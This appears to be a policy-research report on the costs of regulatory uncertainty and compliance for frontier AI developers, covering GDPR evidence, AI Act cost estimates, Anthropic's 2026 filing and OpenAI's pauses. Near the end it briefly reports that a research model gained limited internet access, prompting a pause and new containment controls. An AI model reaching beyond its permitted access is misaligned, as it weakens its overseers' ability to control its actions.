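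Johnson and colleagues measured regulators' strictness using a 2008 survey that asked 4,835 organisations how strict their national regulator was. Germany and Sweden were rated strictest, and Bulgaria and Greece most lenient. After allowing for other differences between websites, Johnson and colleagues found no clear link between strictness alone and how many suppliers a site dropped. But sites used fewer suppliers when more people were searching online for information about the GDPR, and this link was weaker in countries with strict regulators.

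Johnson and colleagues speculate that websites expected lenient regulators to react to public attention and strict ones to enforce the law more consistently. If so, companies with a less predictable regulator were adjusting their conduct to the news, which would be a drawback of regulators' discretion. The evidence is thin. Johnson and colleagues call both measures flawed, because the survey used to measure strictness was ten years old and searches mostly reflect news coverage. A strict regulator is also not necessarily a clear one. They mention that the GDPR's effects on technology investment and website activity also varied with this measure of strictness, but those results have the same limitation.

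For six months after GDPR enforcement began, it was unclear when a company outside the EU counted as "targeting" people inside it. The European Data Protection Board clarified this in November 2018. Johnson and colleagues saw no sudden change in the use of suppliers then, but they were scanning sites only every four weeks by that time, and the question mattered mainly to sites outside Europe.

Events in 2020 and 2021 are more informative. The advertising industry introduced a revised standard for recording consent in autumn 2020, and France's regulator set a compliance deadline in spring 2021. Both probably gave websites a better idea of what they had to do and made penalties seem more likely. Websites again reduced their number of suppliers, and concentration rose again. If websites had preferred Google mainly because the rules were unclear, clearer expectations should have helped smaller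 suppliers. The increase suggests that pressure to comply was more important. The test of uncertainty is imperfect because the clearer expectations and the greater threat of punishment came together.

In his review *Economic research on privacy regulation*, Johnson (2023) concludes that most, though not all, studies found that the GDPR harmed firms. He lists uneven enforcement and the lack of good control groups among the main difficulties in this research. These problems also make it risky to attribute any particular share of the harm to regulatory uncertainty.

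### From millions of firms to a handful

The GDPR applies to restaurants and one-person app developers, while frontier safety laws mostly apply to a few very large companies. Most of the evidence on firm size therefore concerns companies that a frontier law would exempt. In their working paper, Chen and colleagues define a large firm as one with at least 500 employees. Their results cannot show whether Google would cope better than Anthropic, or what would happen to a developer that had just grown large enough for the law to cover it.

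The effect on production costs that Demirer and colleagues found was small because data storage is a small part of most companies' spending. But a frontier safety law is more likely to cost a developer money by delaying a model, and none of these studies measured how long companies delayed their products.

The finding about website suppliers may carry over better, because it depends on customers' choices. A bank that is unsure whether it will be blamed for an AI model's mistakes may prefer a famous developer's model, even if a smaller developer's model is just as good and exempt from the law. It would have less reason to if the law made only developers responsible. Google's success with websites also depended on its position in that market, so the benefit might go to one or two AI companies rather than frontier developers in general.

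Websites with a small share of European visitors cut about twice as many suppliers as those with mostly European visitors. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because the maximum fine was the same percentage of worldwide revenue for both groups, while the first group earned less from Europe. Under the GDPR, a company with €10 billion in worldwide revenue risks a fine of up to €400 million whether it earns €500 million or €8 billion in the EU. The EU's AI Act also bases fines on worldwide revenue. A frontier developer of that size earning €500 million in the EU could pay such a fine and stay solvent, but it would have a stronger reason than one earning €8 billion there to keep a new model out of Europe until it knew what the regulator would accept.

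## Cost estimates and surveys for AI rules

Studies of the GDPR could compare companies before and after the law took effect, but most figures for the cost of AI rules are forecasts or companies' accounts of their own experience. Campaigners, journalists and researchers have repeated two of these figures so often that the conditions attached to them have been lost.

### The 17% overhead and the €400,000 bill

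While the European Commission was preparing the AI Act, it commissioned an estimate of what the law would cost. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) considered a hypothetical AI product that costs €170,000 to develop. It listed the tasks that five proposed requirements would create and estimated how long each would take, using standard tables from Germany's statistical office. The largest costs were for making the product robust and accurate (€10,733) and providing human oversight (€7,764). The total was €29,277 a year, or 17% of the development cost.

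The 17% applies to a high-risk product whose maker does none of the required work already. Renda and colleagues expected companies to do some of that work anyway and to get better at the rest, so they cut their estimate for 2025 by about 36%, to about 11%. They also left out fees for outside lawyers and consultants, one of the main costs of uncertainty, because these vary so much from firm to firm. Even the compliance cost was hard to forecast, since the bodies that would certify products struggled to name a price before anyone had defined the requirements and tests.

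The €400,000 comes from a different part of the same study. Makers of high-risk systems would need a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for how they design, test and monitor their products. Renda and colleagues estimated that setting up a new one would cost €193,000 to €330,000 and maintaining it would cost €71,400 a year, and that a company could spread most of this over several products.

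Mueller, of the think tank Center for Data Innovation, used these estimates in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, which said that a typical small or mid-sized firm with a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000. CEPS, the research institute that led the original study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had probably applied the 17% to all spending on AI, although the main duties would cover only about a tenth of AI systems. CEPS added that the €400,000 looked like the highest set-up cost plus a year's maintenance.

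Mueller defended counting the quality system as a cost. Commission staff replied that most companies making AI already had one, so including it would be "misleading", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). Both sides have a point, because a start-up might well have to build a quality system that an established manufacturer would already have.

Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, calculated that the cost would reduce an average small firm's profits by 40%. He assumed a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10%, or €1 million in profit. A firm would lose that much only in the first year, and only if it had to build the most expensive version from scratch. After that, maintenance would take about 7% of its profits.

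Writers were still citing these figures in 2026. In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) repeat the €400,000 figure and give 17% as the upper limit on compliance's share of an AI system's total expense. A Fortune commentary on American state laws attributes a 17% overhead to "industry estimates", without mentioning Europe or high-risk systems.

### The PerceptIn case

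The same commentary claims that PerceptIn, a self-driving vehicle start-up, budgeted $10,000 to comply with America's AI regulations, paid more than $344,000 for each deployment, and has since gone out of business.

The figures in *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (Wu and Liu, 2023) come from PerceptIn's own chief operating officer and chief executive. The paper describes projects in China, Europe and Japan, but none in the United States. PerceptIn budgeted $10,000 for one pilot in a European city and ended up spending $200,000, twenty times as much. The $344,000 is an average across the company's deployment projects, so comparing it with the $10,000 budget for a single pilot makes the overrun look much worse than it was.

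The case also did not involve the kind of AI safety law that covers frontier developers. PerceptIn needed permission to run driverless vehicles, and a city would want to know that those vehicles were safe even if the city had no AI law.

The case still illustrates regulatory ambiguity and official discretion. China had no relevant rules when PerceptIn started there, so the company wrote its own testing plan and spent $25,000 a month simulating real conditions, partly to convince officials. In the European city, officials asked how it would reduce the risks in 40 scenarios, and every answer led to more questions. PerceptIn had set aside 20 working days to answer them and needed 400. In Japan, it spent $500,000 and more than two years on preparation and publicity to win the government's confidence. Wu and Liu's earlier paper, *Dilemma of the Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Landscape* (2021),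 reports that vehicles waited at least eight months for commercial deployment after they were technically ready.

PerceptIn went through a process that in some ways resembles the regime Schuett and colleagues recommend, in which a company makes its own case for safety and officials decide whether it is good enough. A frontier developer could get stuck in the same cycle of questions, though it could pay for 400 working days much more easily. Engineers are not building anything while they answer officials, and Wu and Liu point out that this cost is hidden because the engineers' salaries are recorded as research and development.

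No one can say how much of the $200,000 was a cost of uncertainty, because a clear rule might also have required plans for all 40 scenarios, and a careful company would have prepared some of them anyway. Wu and Liu also had an interest in the answer, since they were promoting a business model in which specialist firms handle compliance for start-ups.

Wu and Liu also simulated a 200% rise in fixed compliance costs, which turned a start-up's 13% profit margin into a 7% loss. They assumed a start-up with $2 million in revenue and $260,000 in profit, then added $400,000 to its costs. The "tech giant" in their comparison has revenue of only $20 million. Fortune's commentary credits the finding to "Harvard Kennedy School researchers". That probably refers to *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization Maybe Holding Start-Ups Back*, an article in the student journal HKS Student Policy Review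 that retold the PerceptIn story.

### Estimates for frontier developers

Estimates for the largest models are very different. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models, the strictest version then under negotiation. It counted only the extra work of testing by company staff and outsiders, technical documentation and a quality management system.

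The Future Society assumed that a model trained with 10²⁴ computing operations would require five additional compliance staff for three months at San Francisco salaries. With outside testing and documentation, compliance costs about €820,000, or 1.3% of the €61 million needed to build the model. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, compliance costs about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of the €2 billion investment.

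These percentages are low partly because The Future Society counted the full price of the chips as an investment in one model, although a developer can use the same chips for later models. Counting only one model's share of the price would make the percentages higher. The Future Society was also arguing for stricter rules, and it called its calculations back-of-the-envelope. But even if the true compliance cost were ten times as high as estimated, it would be less than 1% of the investment in the largest model.

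Compliance costs also grow much more slowly than investment. The larger model needs 33 times the investment but only about 1.7 times the compliance spending, which supports the argument that fixed costs weigh most on developers just large enough for the law to cover.

Under President Biden, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required companies with very large models or computing clusters to report every quarter and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that the department estimated the rule would take 5,000 hours a year in total and cover at most 15 companies. That is about 333 hours each if all 15 had to report. Even if lawyers did all the work, at the $101 an hour that California assumes in a similar estimate, each company would pay about $34,000 a year.

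Industry groups told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. Rinehart asked three chatbots to imagine themselves as compliance officers, and their answers, which are also guesses, ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours for the first year. Official estimates of paperwork deserve little trust. Rinehart cites a review of 200 of them by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found that one was too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

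None of these disagreements matters much to a company that can spend billions on a model. Under the rule, only the duty to answer follow-up questions could have become expensive, because its cost depended on how many questions officials asked.

| Estimate | What it covers | Cost | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renda and colleagues | Five EU requirements for one high-risk product | €29,277 a year | 17% of development cost |
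| Wu and Liu | Average PerceptIn deployment | $344,000 | 230% of research and development cost |
| The Future Society | Draft EU rules, model at 10²⁴ operations | About €820,000 | 1.3% of investment |
| The Future Society | Draft EU rules, model at 10²⁶ operations | About €1.4 million | 0.07% of investment |
| Rinehart, from the official estimate | Proposed US reporting rule | 333 hours a year | No comparison given |

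The two frontier estimates make it very plausible that a frontier developer can afford to test a model and write reports about it, though neither covers the specific rules that developers face today, such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Both also leave out the cost of delay, which could be far larger. If investors expect a return of 10% a year on the €2 billion that the largest model requires, each month of delay costs about €17 million, twelve times the estimated cost of compliance, before counting any customers lost to rivals.

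### An attempt to price uncertainty

Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), a study for the British government, tried to estimate the cost of uncertainty separately from compliance costs. It compared two ways of regulating AI, one with a new central regulator and one that adds AI to the work of existing regulators. In the annexes, Frontier Economics notes that most such studies, including the one for the European Commission, estimate only compliance costs.

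The calculation starts from a newspaper index of policy uncertainty. In Britain the index rose by 0.19 points in the month the GDPR took effect, compared with 2.57 points around the Brexit referendum. Frontier Economics assumed that a central AI regulator would also raise it by 0.19 points, and that relying on existing regulators would raise it by 0.10. It then applied a finding from a 2021 paper by Dejuan-Bitria that each one-point rise lowers small and medium-sized firms' investment rate by 4.7 percentage points. A 0.19-point rise would therefore cut their investment rate of 13% to 16% by about 0.9 percentage points, so these firms would invest 6% to 7% less. Frontier Economics assumed this would last two years.

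For large firms, it assumed no effect, because Dejuan-Bitria had found no statistically significant one. That finding gives some support, though not strong support, to the idea that big companies keep investing when policy is uncertain, since a real effect can be too small or too variable for a study to detect. Akey and colleagues also found that the American version of the index reflects the state of the economy as well as uncertainty, and this method has the same weakness.

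In the model, banning some AI products reduces the industry's revenue much more than uncertainty does, even though a ban can be perfectly clear. This is a counterexample to the claim that uncertainty always does more harm than regulation, but the result depends heavily on how many firms Frontier Economics assumed a ban would affect.

### What companies report

Companies can describe problems that an outside estimate would miss. Before proposing the AI Act, the Commission asked for comments on a policy paper, and Renda and colleagues analysed 408 of the longer submissions. In at least 74, respondents called the definition of "high-risk" unclear or said it needed improvement, and in at least 46 they mentioned compliance costs. Up to 344 did not explicitly raise costs. When the consultation asked whether any new mandatory rules should cover only "high-risk" uses of AI, 33 respondents commented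 that the term was unclear and needed more detail.

Respondents thus raised doubts about which products the law would cover at least as often as they raised its cost. But the respondents were self-selected, and not all were companies. Some who called the definition unclear may also have wanted it narrower, which is a complaint about the law's scope rather than its clarity.

Surveys of start-ups on the AI Act have narrower samples. *Sandboxing the AI Act* (2023) draws on interviews with nine small European companies, mostly with their chief executives. Its publisher, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, picked the companies from nominees for its own start-up award. The *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) covered AI start-ups and venture capital firms that invest in such companies. Both date from before the EU adopted the law, so respondents were predicting the effects of a text that could still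 change.

A company that dislikes a proposed rule has a reason to predict a high cost, and it faces no penalty if the prediction is wrong. Surveys of this kind also lack a comparison group. If start-ups expect the AI Act to slow them down, a researcher needs to know whether they would expect the same from a clear law that was just as strict. A survey could test this by showing half the companies a duty to carry out "adequate testing" and the other half a list of five tests, then asking both groups what they would spend.

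Respondents and researchers tend to conflate unclear rules with overly rigid ones unless a question separates them. In *The Challenges of Balancing AI Compliance and Technological Innovations in Critical Sectors*, Enkhtaivan and Uwaoma (2026) reviewed 45 articles and report concern that "unclear or overly rigid" frameworks discourage innovation, particularly at smaller firms. Adding detail would help fix an unclear framework but could make a rigid one worse.

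The American Innovators Network, which campaigns for small technology companies, paid for a start-up roundtable in New York on 3 June 2026, and one of its advisers gave the opening remarks, so the discussion is best treated as sponsored testimony. According to Axios, which hosted the event, guests feared that differing state laws would overwhelm small teams and that large companies would use regulation to keep them out. One founder said it was nearly impossible to comply with every privacy law that applied to a company. This complaint concerns privacy law rather than AI rules, and the number of laws as much as their clarity.

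Another founder wanted start-ups to get new frontier models before the public does. The worry is that if regulators let large companies use a model early, competing start-ups will fall behind, whatever they spend on compliance. The roundtable produced no data on how often that happens.

Asking people why they stopped a particular project is probably more reliable than asking whether regulation hurts them. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, surveyed people who commission, build or oversee AI systems, and let them select any number of reasons from six categories. The 28 usable responses described 12 abandoned projects and five that the respondent thought should have been abandoned. Respondents cited technical and other development problems in 14 of these 17 cases, and legal or regulatory concerns in one, an internal tool for software engineers. That respondent also selected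 every other category.

Chappidi and Singh also examined 91 abandoned systems from a public database of AI controversies. Legal concerns contributed to 37 of these, according to their table (their text gives 38). Legal concerns are common in this sample because systems enter the database by causing a scandal, usually after release, and scandals attract regulators. Many of the concerns involved data protection and discrimination law, so some systems may have been abandoned because they plainly broke a rule.

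The survey is too small to show that legal uncertainty rarely stops AI projects. The researchers recruited respondents through professional networks, and the survey does not cover frontier models. It is still a reason to be careful with claims that unclear law is a leading cause of failed projects, especially when those claims come from people who were asked only about the law.

### Whether AI will make compliance cheap

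If compliance is mostly office work, AI may soon do much of it. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, argue that progress in AI will lower the cost of regulating AI, though they place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over how much regulation is desirable. In their view, AI agents will be able to test models for dangerous abilities, watch for security incidents, write transparency reports, follow changes in the law and correspond with regulators. Agents will help less where a law requires human testers or physical security, and they can't shorten a fixed waiting period.

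Automating testing and documentation would help small companies more than frontier developers. By The Future Society's figures, these tasks already cost almost nothing compared with a large model, so automating them would remove the compliance cost that matters least to frontier developers. Developers would still face delays wherever they had to wait for an official's decision.

O'Keefe and Frazier also propose "automatability triggers", under which a law takes effect only once AI can handle compliance cheaply. In their example, a law restricts the export of models that make it much easier to engineer a pathogen. It would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce finds that an automated system can identify which models are covered, with error rates of at most 1% and costs of at most $10,000 per test. They acknowledge that dangerous models might be developed before such a system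 exists.

A trigger would limit compliance costs but add uncertainty about timing, because the start date would depend on an official's judgment and developers would not know it in advance. A trigger also works better for laws with measurable tests, because someone must know the right answers to check that a system is wrong no more than 1% of the time. This is feasible when the test is, for example, whether a model raises an untrained person's chance of success by 50%. If the law instead sets a duty to keep risk at an "acceptable" level, nobody knows the right answers until officials have decided some cases.

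Marino and Lane face a similar difficulty. They want software that continuously checks an AI system for violations and fixes them, and they insist that it must rarely pass a system that breaks the law. That requirement is clear only where the law is clear. They describe the technical obstacles in detail, including the unsolved problem of verifying information from outside suppliers without seeing it directly.

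AI can still reduce ambiguity somewhat. It could read every decision and speech a regulator has published, as the compliance staff in Black's account tried to do, and give a developer a better forecast. In the earlier example of a vague standard, reducing the standard deviation from $40 million to $20 million would lower the developer's expected cost from $171 million to $143 million. That is still $43 million more than a clear rule would cost, because officials have not yet made a decision that more reading could reveal.

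O'Keefe and Frazier's best answer to this problem is to automate the regulator as well. A government AI system could respond to a request for guidance almost instantly. If the regulator had to stand by the response, the developer would know what to do. Someone in government would still have to take responsibility for the standard the system applied.

Their proposal for approved compliance software could reduce uncertainty further. A company that used the software properly might be legally presumed to have complied, or even be protected from negligence suits. This would give developers much of the certainty of a detailed rule. As with a detailed rule, though, they would have a strong reason to build models that pass the software's tests and less reason to look for dangers it does not test for.

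## What company filings and finances show

When Schuett and colleagues wrote in 2024, outsiders could see little of OpenAI's or Anthropic's finances. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company must file before it first offers shares to the public. The filing shows how much money Anthropic has, how much of it the company has promised to others, and what the company tells investors about regulation.

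### Anthropic's income and savings

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the following three months, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The three-month figure is about twelve times the revenue for the same months of 2025.

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports a further net loss of $23.3 billion for the third quarter. These losses are mostly an accounting charge on convertible notes, a kind of debt that turns into shares, because the notes became more expensive on paper as the company's value rose. The operating loss, the amount by which the cost of running the business exceeded revenue, was $693 million in the first half and $567 million in the third quarter.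 Anthropic attributed the third-quarter operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations to charity.

At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. It has used up little of its investors' money. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion.

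Anthropic raised more in November. Two days before trading began, its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The company and some existing shareholders sold 980 million at $83, for about $81 billion, of which about $79 billion went to Anthropic before fees (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*). The $81 billion total was a third more than the proposed sale would have raised at the middle of its price range. Unsettled law did not stop Anthropic from raising money, even though investors had read long warnings about regulation by then, but nobody can say what the shares would have sold for if the law had been settled.

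On its first day of trading, Anthropic's market value fell from $2.01 trillion just before noon to about $1.75 trillion at the close, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The fall of roughly $260 billion was larger than all the cash and credit Anthropic had, including the proceeds of the IPO, but it did not reduce the company's cash.

Anthropic could stay solvent through an ordinary legal dispute. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue for developers of general-purpose models. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year, so the largest fine would be about $2 billion, or 1.4% of the money it had available in September. But Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

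### Money already promised

Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion over the next two decades, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months. Its September funds plus the November proceeds would cover three years of payments at that rate, even if customers paid nothing. Ortutay still expects the company's planned spending to use up its cash quickly unless it raises more.

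Many of these commitments are hard to cancel. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) examines seven computing contracts worth $630 billion and finds that 70%, or $441 billion, is "non-cancellable", meaning Anthropic must pay it whether or not it uses the capacity. Other deals are easier to end. The website Your AI Reference (2026) relays a CNBC report that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for a data centre in Memphis, and that either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice.

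Anthropic's customers have promised much less in return. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, contracts covered only about $10.8 billion of future revenue. Customers have shown little sign of leaving, though. By the company's own measure, existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September as they had a year before.

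A company in this position is wealthy but has limited room to slow down without losing much. Suppose a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10%. At its third-quarter sales rate, each month of delay would cost it about $565 million in revenue. If its costs fell in proportion, it would lose only about $85 million in profit, since its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and the donation charges, was 15%. But if its computing bill stayed the same, nearly all of the $565 million would come out of profit, and a one-month delay would reduce the quarter's adjusted operating profit of about $2.5 billion by about 22%.

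The actual loss would probably be smaller, because Anthropic could use the idle capacity to train other models or serve existing customers. It could also let some of its short-term rentals lapse. But short-term rentals cost significantly more than long contracts, and Anthropic plans to replace them with long-term capacity as its own data centre projects come online. This will make each unit of computing cheaper but a delay more costly, because Anthropic could let less of its capacity lapse.

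None of this threatens the company's survival, but it gives managers a strong reason to avoid delay. They might choose the safety evidence a regulator is likely to accept fastest, even if slower work would reveal more dangers.

Unsettled law has not stopped Anthropic from investing. Its commitment to Google's cloud business rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between two versions of the filing a week apart, while it was warning investors that new export restrictions were possible. German power companies also kept investing despite regulatory uncertainty in the study by Hoffmann and colleagues, and models of investment races predict this behavior.

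### Richer and poorer rivals

Google is in a stronger position. Its parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of over $400 billion and profit of over $130 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising. If a regulator delayed an Anthropic model, Anthropic would still owe Google for most of the computing power it had reserved, assuming its contract with Google is as firm as most of the others.

Ortutay notes that SpaceX's AI division, like OpenAI and Anthropic, has lost more money than it has made. But during a delay, SpaceX can also earn money from rockets, satellites, and renting computing power to a competitor. It raised about $75 billion in its own share offering in June 2026, and investors valued it at about $1.95 trillion in November.

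OpenAI is harder to assess because it does not plan to go public until 2027. Your AI Reference reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion. The money raised is ample for lawyers and fines, but OpenAI does not publish its accounts, so outsiders cannot compare its savings with its commitments.

Smaller developers have far less money. The French company Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, at a valuation of €11.7 billion. Anthropic now takes in about as much revenue every 11 days as Mistral raised in that round. Zhipu, a Chinese laboratory that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, reported in its prospectus that it had revenue of 312 million yuan (about $43 million) and a loss of nearly 3 billion yuan (about $410 million) in 2024.

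To compare what regulation might cost a large and a small developer, suppose each releases four models a year and spends $2 million per model on testing and paperwork, somewhat more than The Future Society's estimate for the largest models. Suppose also that each delays one model by a month, and that this model would have raised the developer's revenue by 10%.

| | Anthropic | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|
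| Annual revenue | $68 billion (third quarter of 2026 × 4) | $43 million (2024) |
| Compliance cost | $8 million | $8 million |
| Compliance cost as a share of revenue | 0.01% | 18% |
| Sales lost in a one-month delay | $565 million | $0.4 million |

Anthropic earns the $8 million in about an hour, so Sacks is right that a large laboratory can absorb fixed costs. But the delay costs Anthropic 70 times as much as compliance. For Zhipu, compliance costs about 20 times as much as the delay.

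The 18% figure overstates Zhipu's difficulty. A developer that loses $410 million a year depends on investors' money, and another $8 million would add only 2% to its losses. Smaller models would also cost less to test, and many frontier laws would exempt a company with so little revenue. A start-up's main concern is whether investors will keep funding it. Unclear law could make them hesitate, an effect this calculation doesn't include.

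### What Anthropic tells investors about regulation

American companies selling shares must describe the main risks to their business. Anthropic said it might suffer "material revenue losses or business disruptions" from several dealings with the US government, including the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk and the export restrictions of June 2026, according to *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters story of 2 October carried by Business Standard. The company also warned that the government could impose similar restrictions again, and that such measures could damage its reputation however they ended.

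Losing government contracts would cost Anthropic little directly, because they bring in less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). The bigger danger is the reaction of commercial customers. Nolan reports a warning that they might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts because of the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic's savings would not prevent this, because the customers are worried about their own exposure.

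Anthropic also told investors that its views on AI policy could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) takes that wording from an Axios report of 26 October and adds, citing Politico, that the company might face investigations, selective application of rules, or worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. Anthropic told investors that it expects to keep speaking out about AI policy. Axios concluded that the company had no plans to change its behaviour, according to Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026).

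Nearly all of these warnings concern officials' discretion. Ortutay also mentions possible rule changes, noting that newly elected Democrats in Congress promise to crack down on the industry and that the incoming governors of Texas and Georgia have vowed to stop new data centres. Ambiguity, the kind of uncertainty Schuett and colleagues had in mind, hardly appears. But reporters were choosing the most newsworthy passages from about 94 pages of risks, and they rarely report a warning that a legal standard is vague.

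Anthropic did not say how much it lost because of government action, and the amount can't be worked out from its quarterly results. Revenue grew by 144% in the quarter that included the June restrictions. Growth slowed to 47% in the next quarter, but Mowshowitz attributes that to unpopular models, stronger competition from OpenAI and problems with data retention. Revenue is changing so fast that even a large effect on sales might not be visible in the results.

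A company's accounts also leave out any effect on other companies. After the June order, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that such reactive regulation has a "chilling effect" on research, and the magazine suggested that OpenAI might now hesitate to release a model. If OpenAI delayed a release for that reason, the cost would not appear in Anthropic's filing, and OpenAI does not yet publish one.

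### What risk warnings are worth

Companies' lawyers write these warnings defensively. Investors can sue if a company leaves out a risk that later materialises, but the company loses little by listing one that never does. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's warnings ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. The quantum-computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words. Because the warnings are defensive, their length does not show how much riskier one business is than another.

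The best evidence on how companies in general write about AI risk comes from their annual reports. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 reports from over 7,000 American public companies for the years 2020 to 2024. The share of companies mentioning AI in the risk section rose from 4% to 43%. For 2024, 26% of all companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in their business description, while 7% did the reverse.

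The researchers then read 444 sentences on AI risk from 50 of the companies: the ten largest technology firms, a random group of 20, and 20 that first mentioned AI risk in 2024 and did not describe AI as part of their business. Legal risks came up most often, ahead of competition, harm to society and reputation. The large technology firms averaged 17 sentences on legal risk, against eight in the random group. The order of the categories is more reliable than the numbers, because the averages for the third group look wrong. Its 20 firms supplied about 109 of the sentences in the original sample, or five or six each, but their reported average is nine on legal risk alone. The study may have counted only the firms that mentioned such risks.

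The richest companies write the most about AI law, but they also build and sell more AI, operate in more countries and employ more lawyers, so they would write more about it even if it worried them less. The study also can't show whether companies fear compliance costs more than legal uncertainty, because its averages combine the two with lawsuits and copyright problems, even though the researchers labelled them separately when they read the sentences.

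It also found vague, standard wording in all three groups, and no mention of dangerous AI capabilities. By contrast, Anthropic tells investors in its filing that advanced AI could threaten humanity. But the filing was written for prospective shareholders, and Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it barely covers the risks to everyone else and wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public. That prospectus might include information investors have less reason to ask for, such as whether legal pressure has changed what the safety teams work on.

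A warning is more informative when only a company with the problem would have had reason to write it. Reuters noted that companies routinely warn about changes in government policy, and that SpaceX warned in its filing that worse relations with US agencies could hurt its business. Anthropic's general remarks about government attitudes are similarly routine. But its statement that it disabled two models for all customers in June describes a specific event, and the company could face legal penalties if the statement were false.

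Changes between versions of a filing can also be informative. In its November update, Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. Rijo says that meeting this definition could trigger extra safety rules.

### OpenAI's pauses

A company's actions when it has to stop work are better evidence than the fears it reports to investors. OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in 2026. On 18 August, according to Axios, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a second pause. The company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It has since cut frontier training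 off from the live internet and built a system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds.

OpenAI has not published what the pauses cost, but Anthropic's commitments indicate the scale. A company that owes $70 billion a year for computing power pays about $190 million a day. An 11-day pause that left half of that capacity idle would waste about $1.1 billion, less than 1% of the funds Anthropic had in September. A 90-day pause would waste about $8.6 billion. A leading developer could survive either, though the longer pause would also give rivals three months to catch up.

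OpenAI released a new flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so two short pauses did not stop it from competing. This is some evidence against the view that competition makes any delay too damaging to accept. We can infer little from it about delays of several months, such as the seven extra months that makers of pioneering medical devices waited for approval.

A company that chooses to pause can also limit the cost. OpenAI decided which work to stop and when to resume it, and it knew what it had to fix. It stopped work on models in development, so customers could keep using its existing products. When the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June, the company withdrew products customers were already using and could not decide when to bring them back. Companies are also most likely to choose the pauses they can best afford, so voluntary pauses probably understate the cost of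 an imposed one.

An imposed pause can be easier to bear in one respect, because no developer loses ground to a rival if the pause applies to all of them. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not slow down on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. Yet the postponements that VandeHei and Allen reported suggest that Anthropic too can bear some delay alone. When a restriction applies to a single company, as in June, that company can't choose the timing and its competitors keep working.

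Ownership affects both how much delay a company can afford and how much it is willing to accept. Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the directors. The company's legal form also requires it to balance profit against the public benefit. Its managers can therefore accept a costly delay with less fear that shareholders will replace them. Outside shareholders would also have little power to stop them from rushing.

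## Case report: US government control of model releases in 2026

In June 2026, US officials forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models and persuaded OpenAI to delay the public launch of its next one. Congress had passed no AI law specifying when officials could do this or what a developer had to show to get a model back on sale. These events are a rare direct test of how frontier developers cope with uncertainty about how officials will use their discretion. This kind of uncertainty dominated Anthropic's later warnings to investors.

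### The executive order of 2 June

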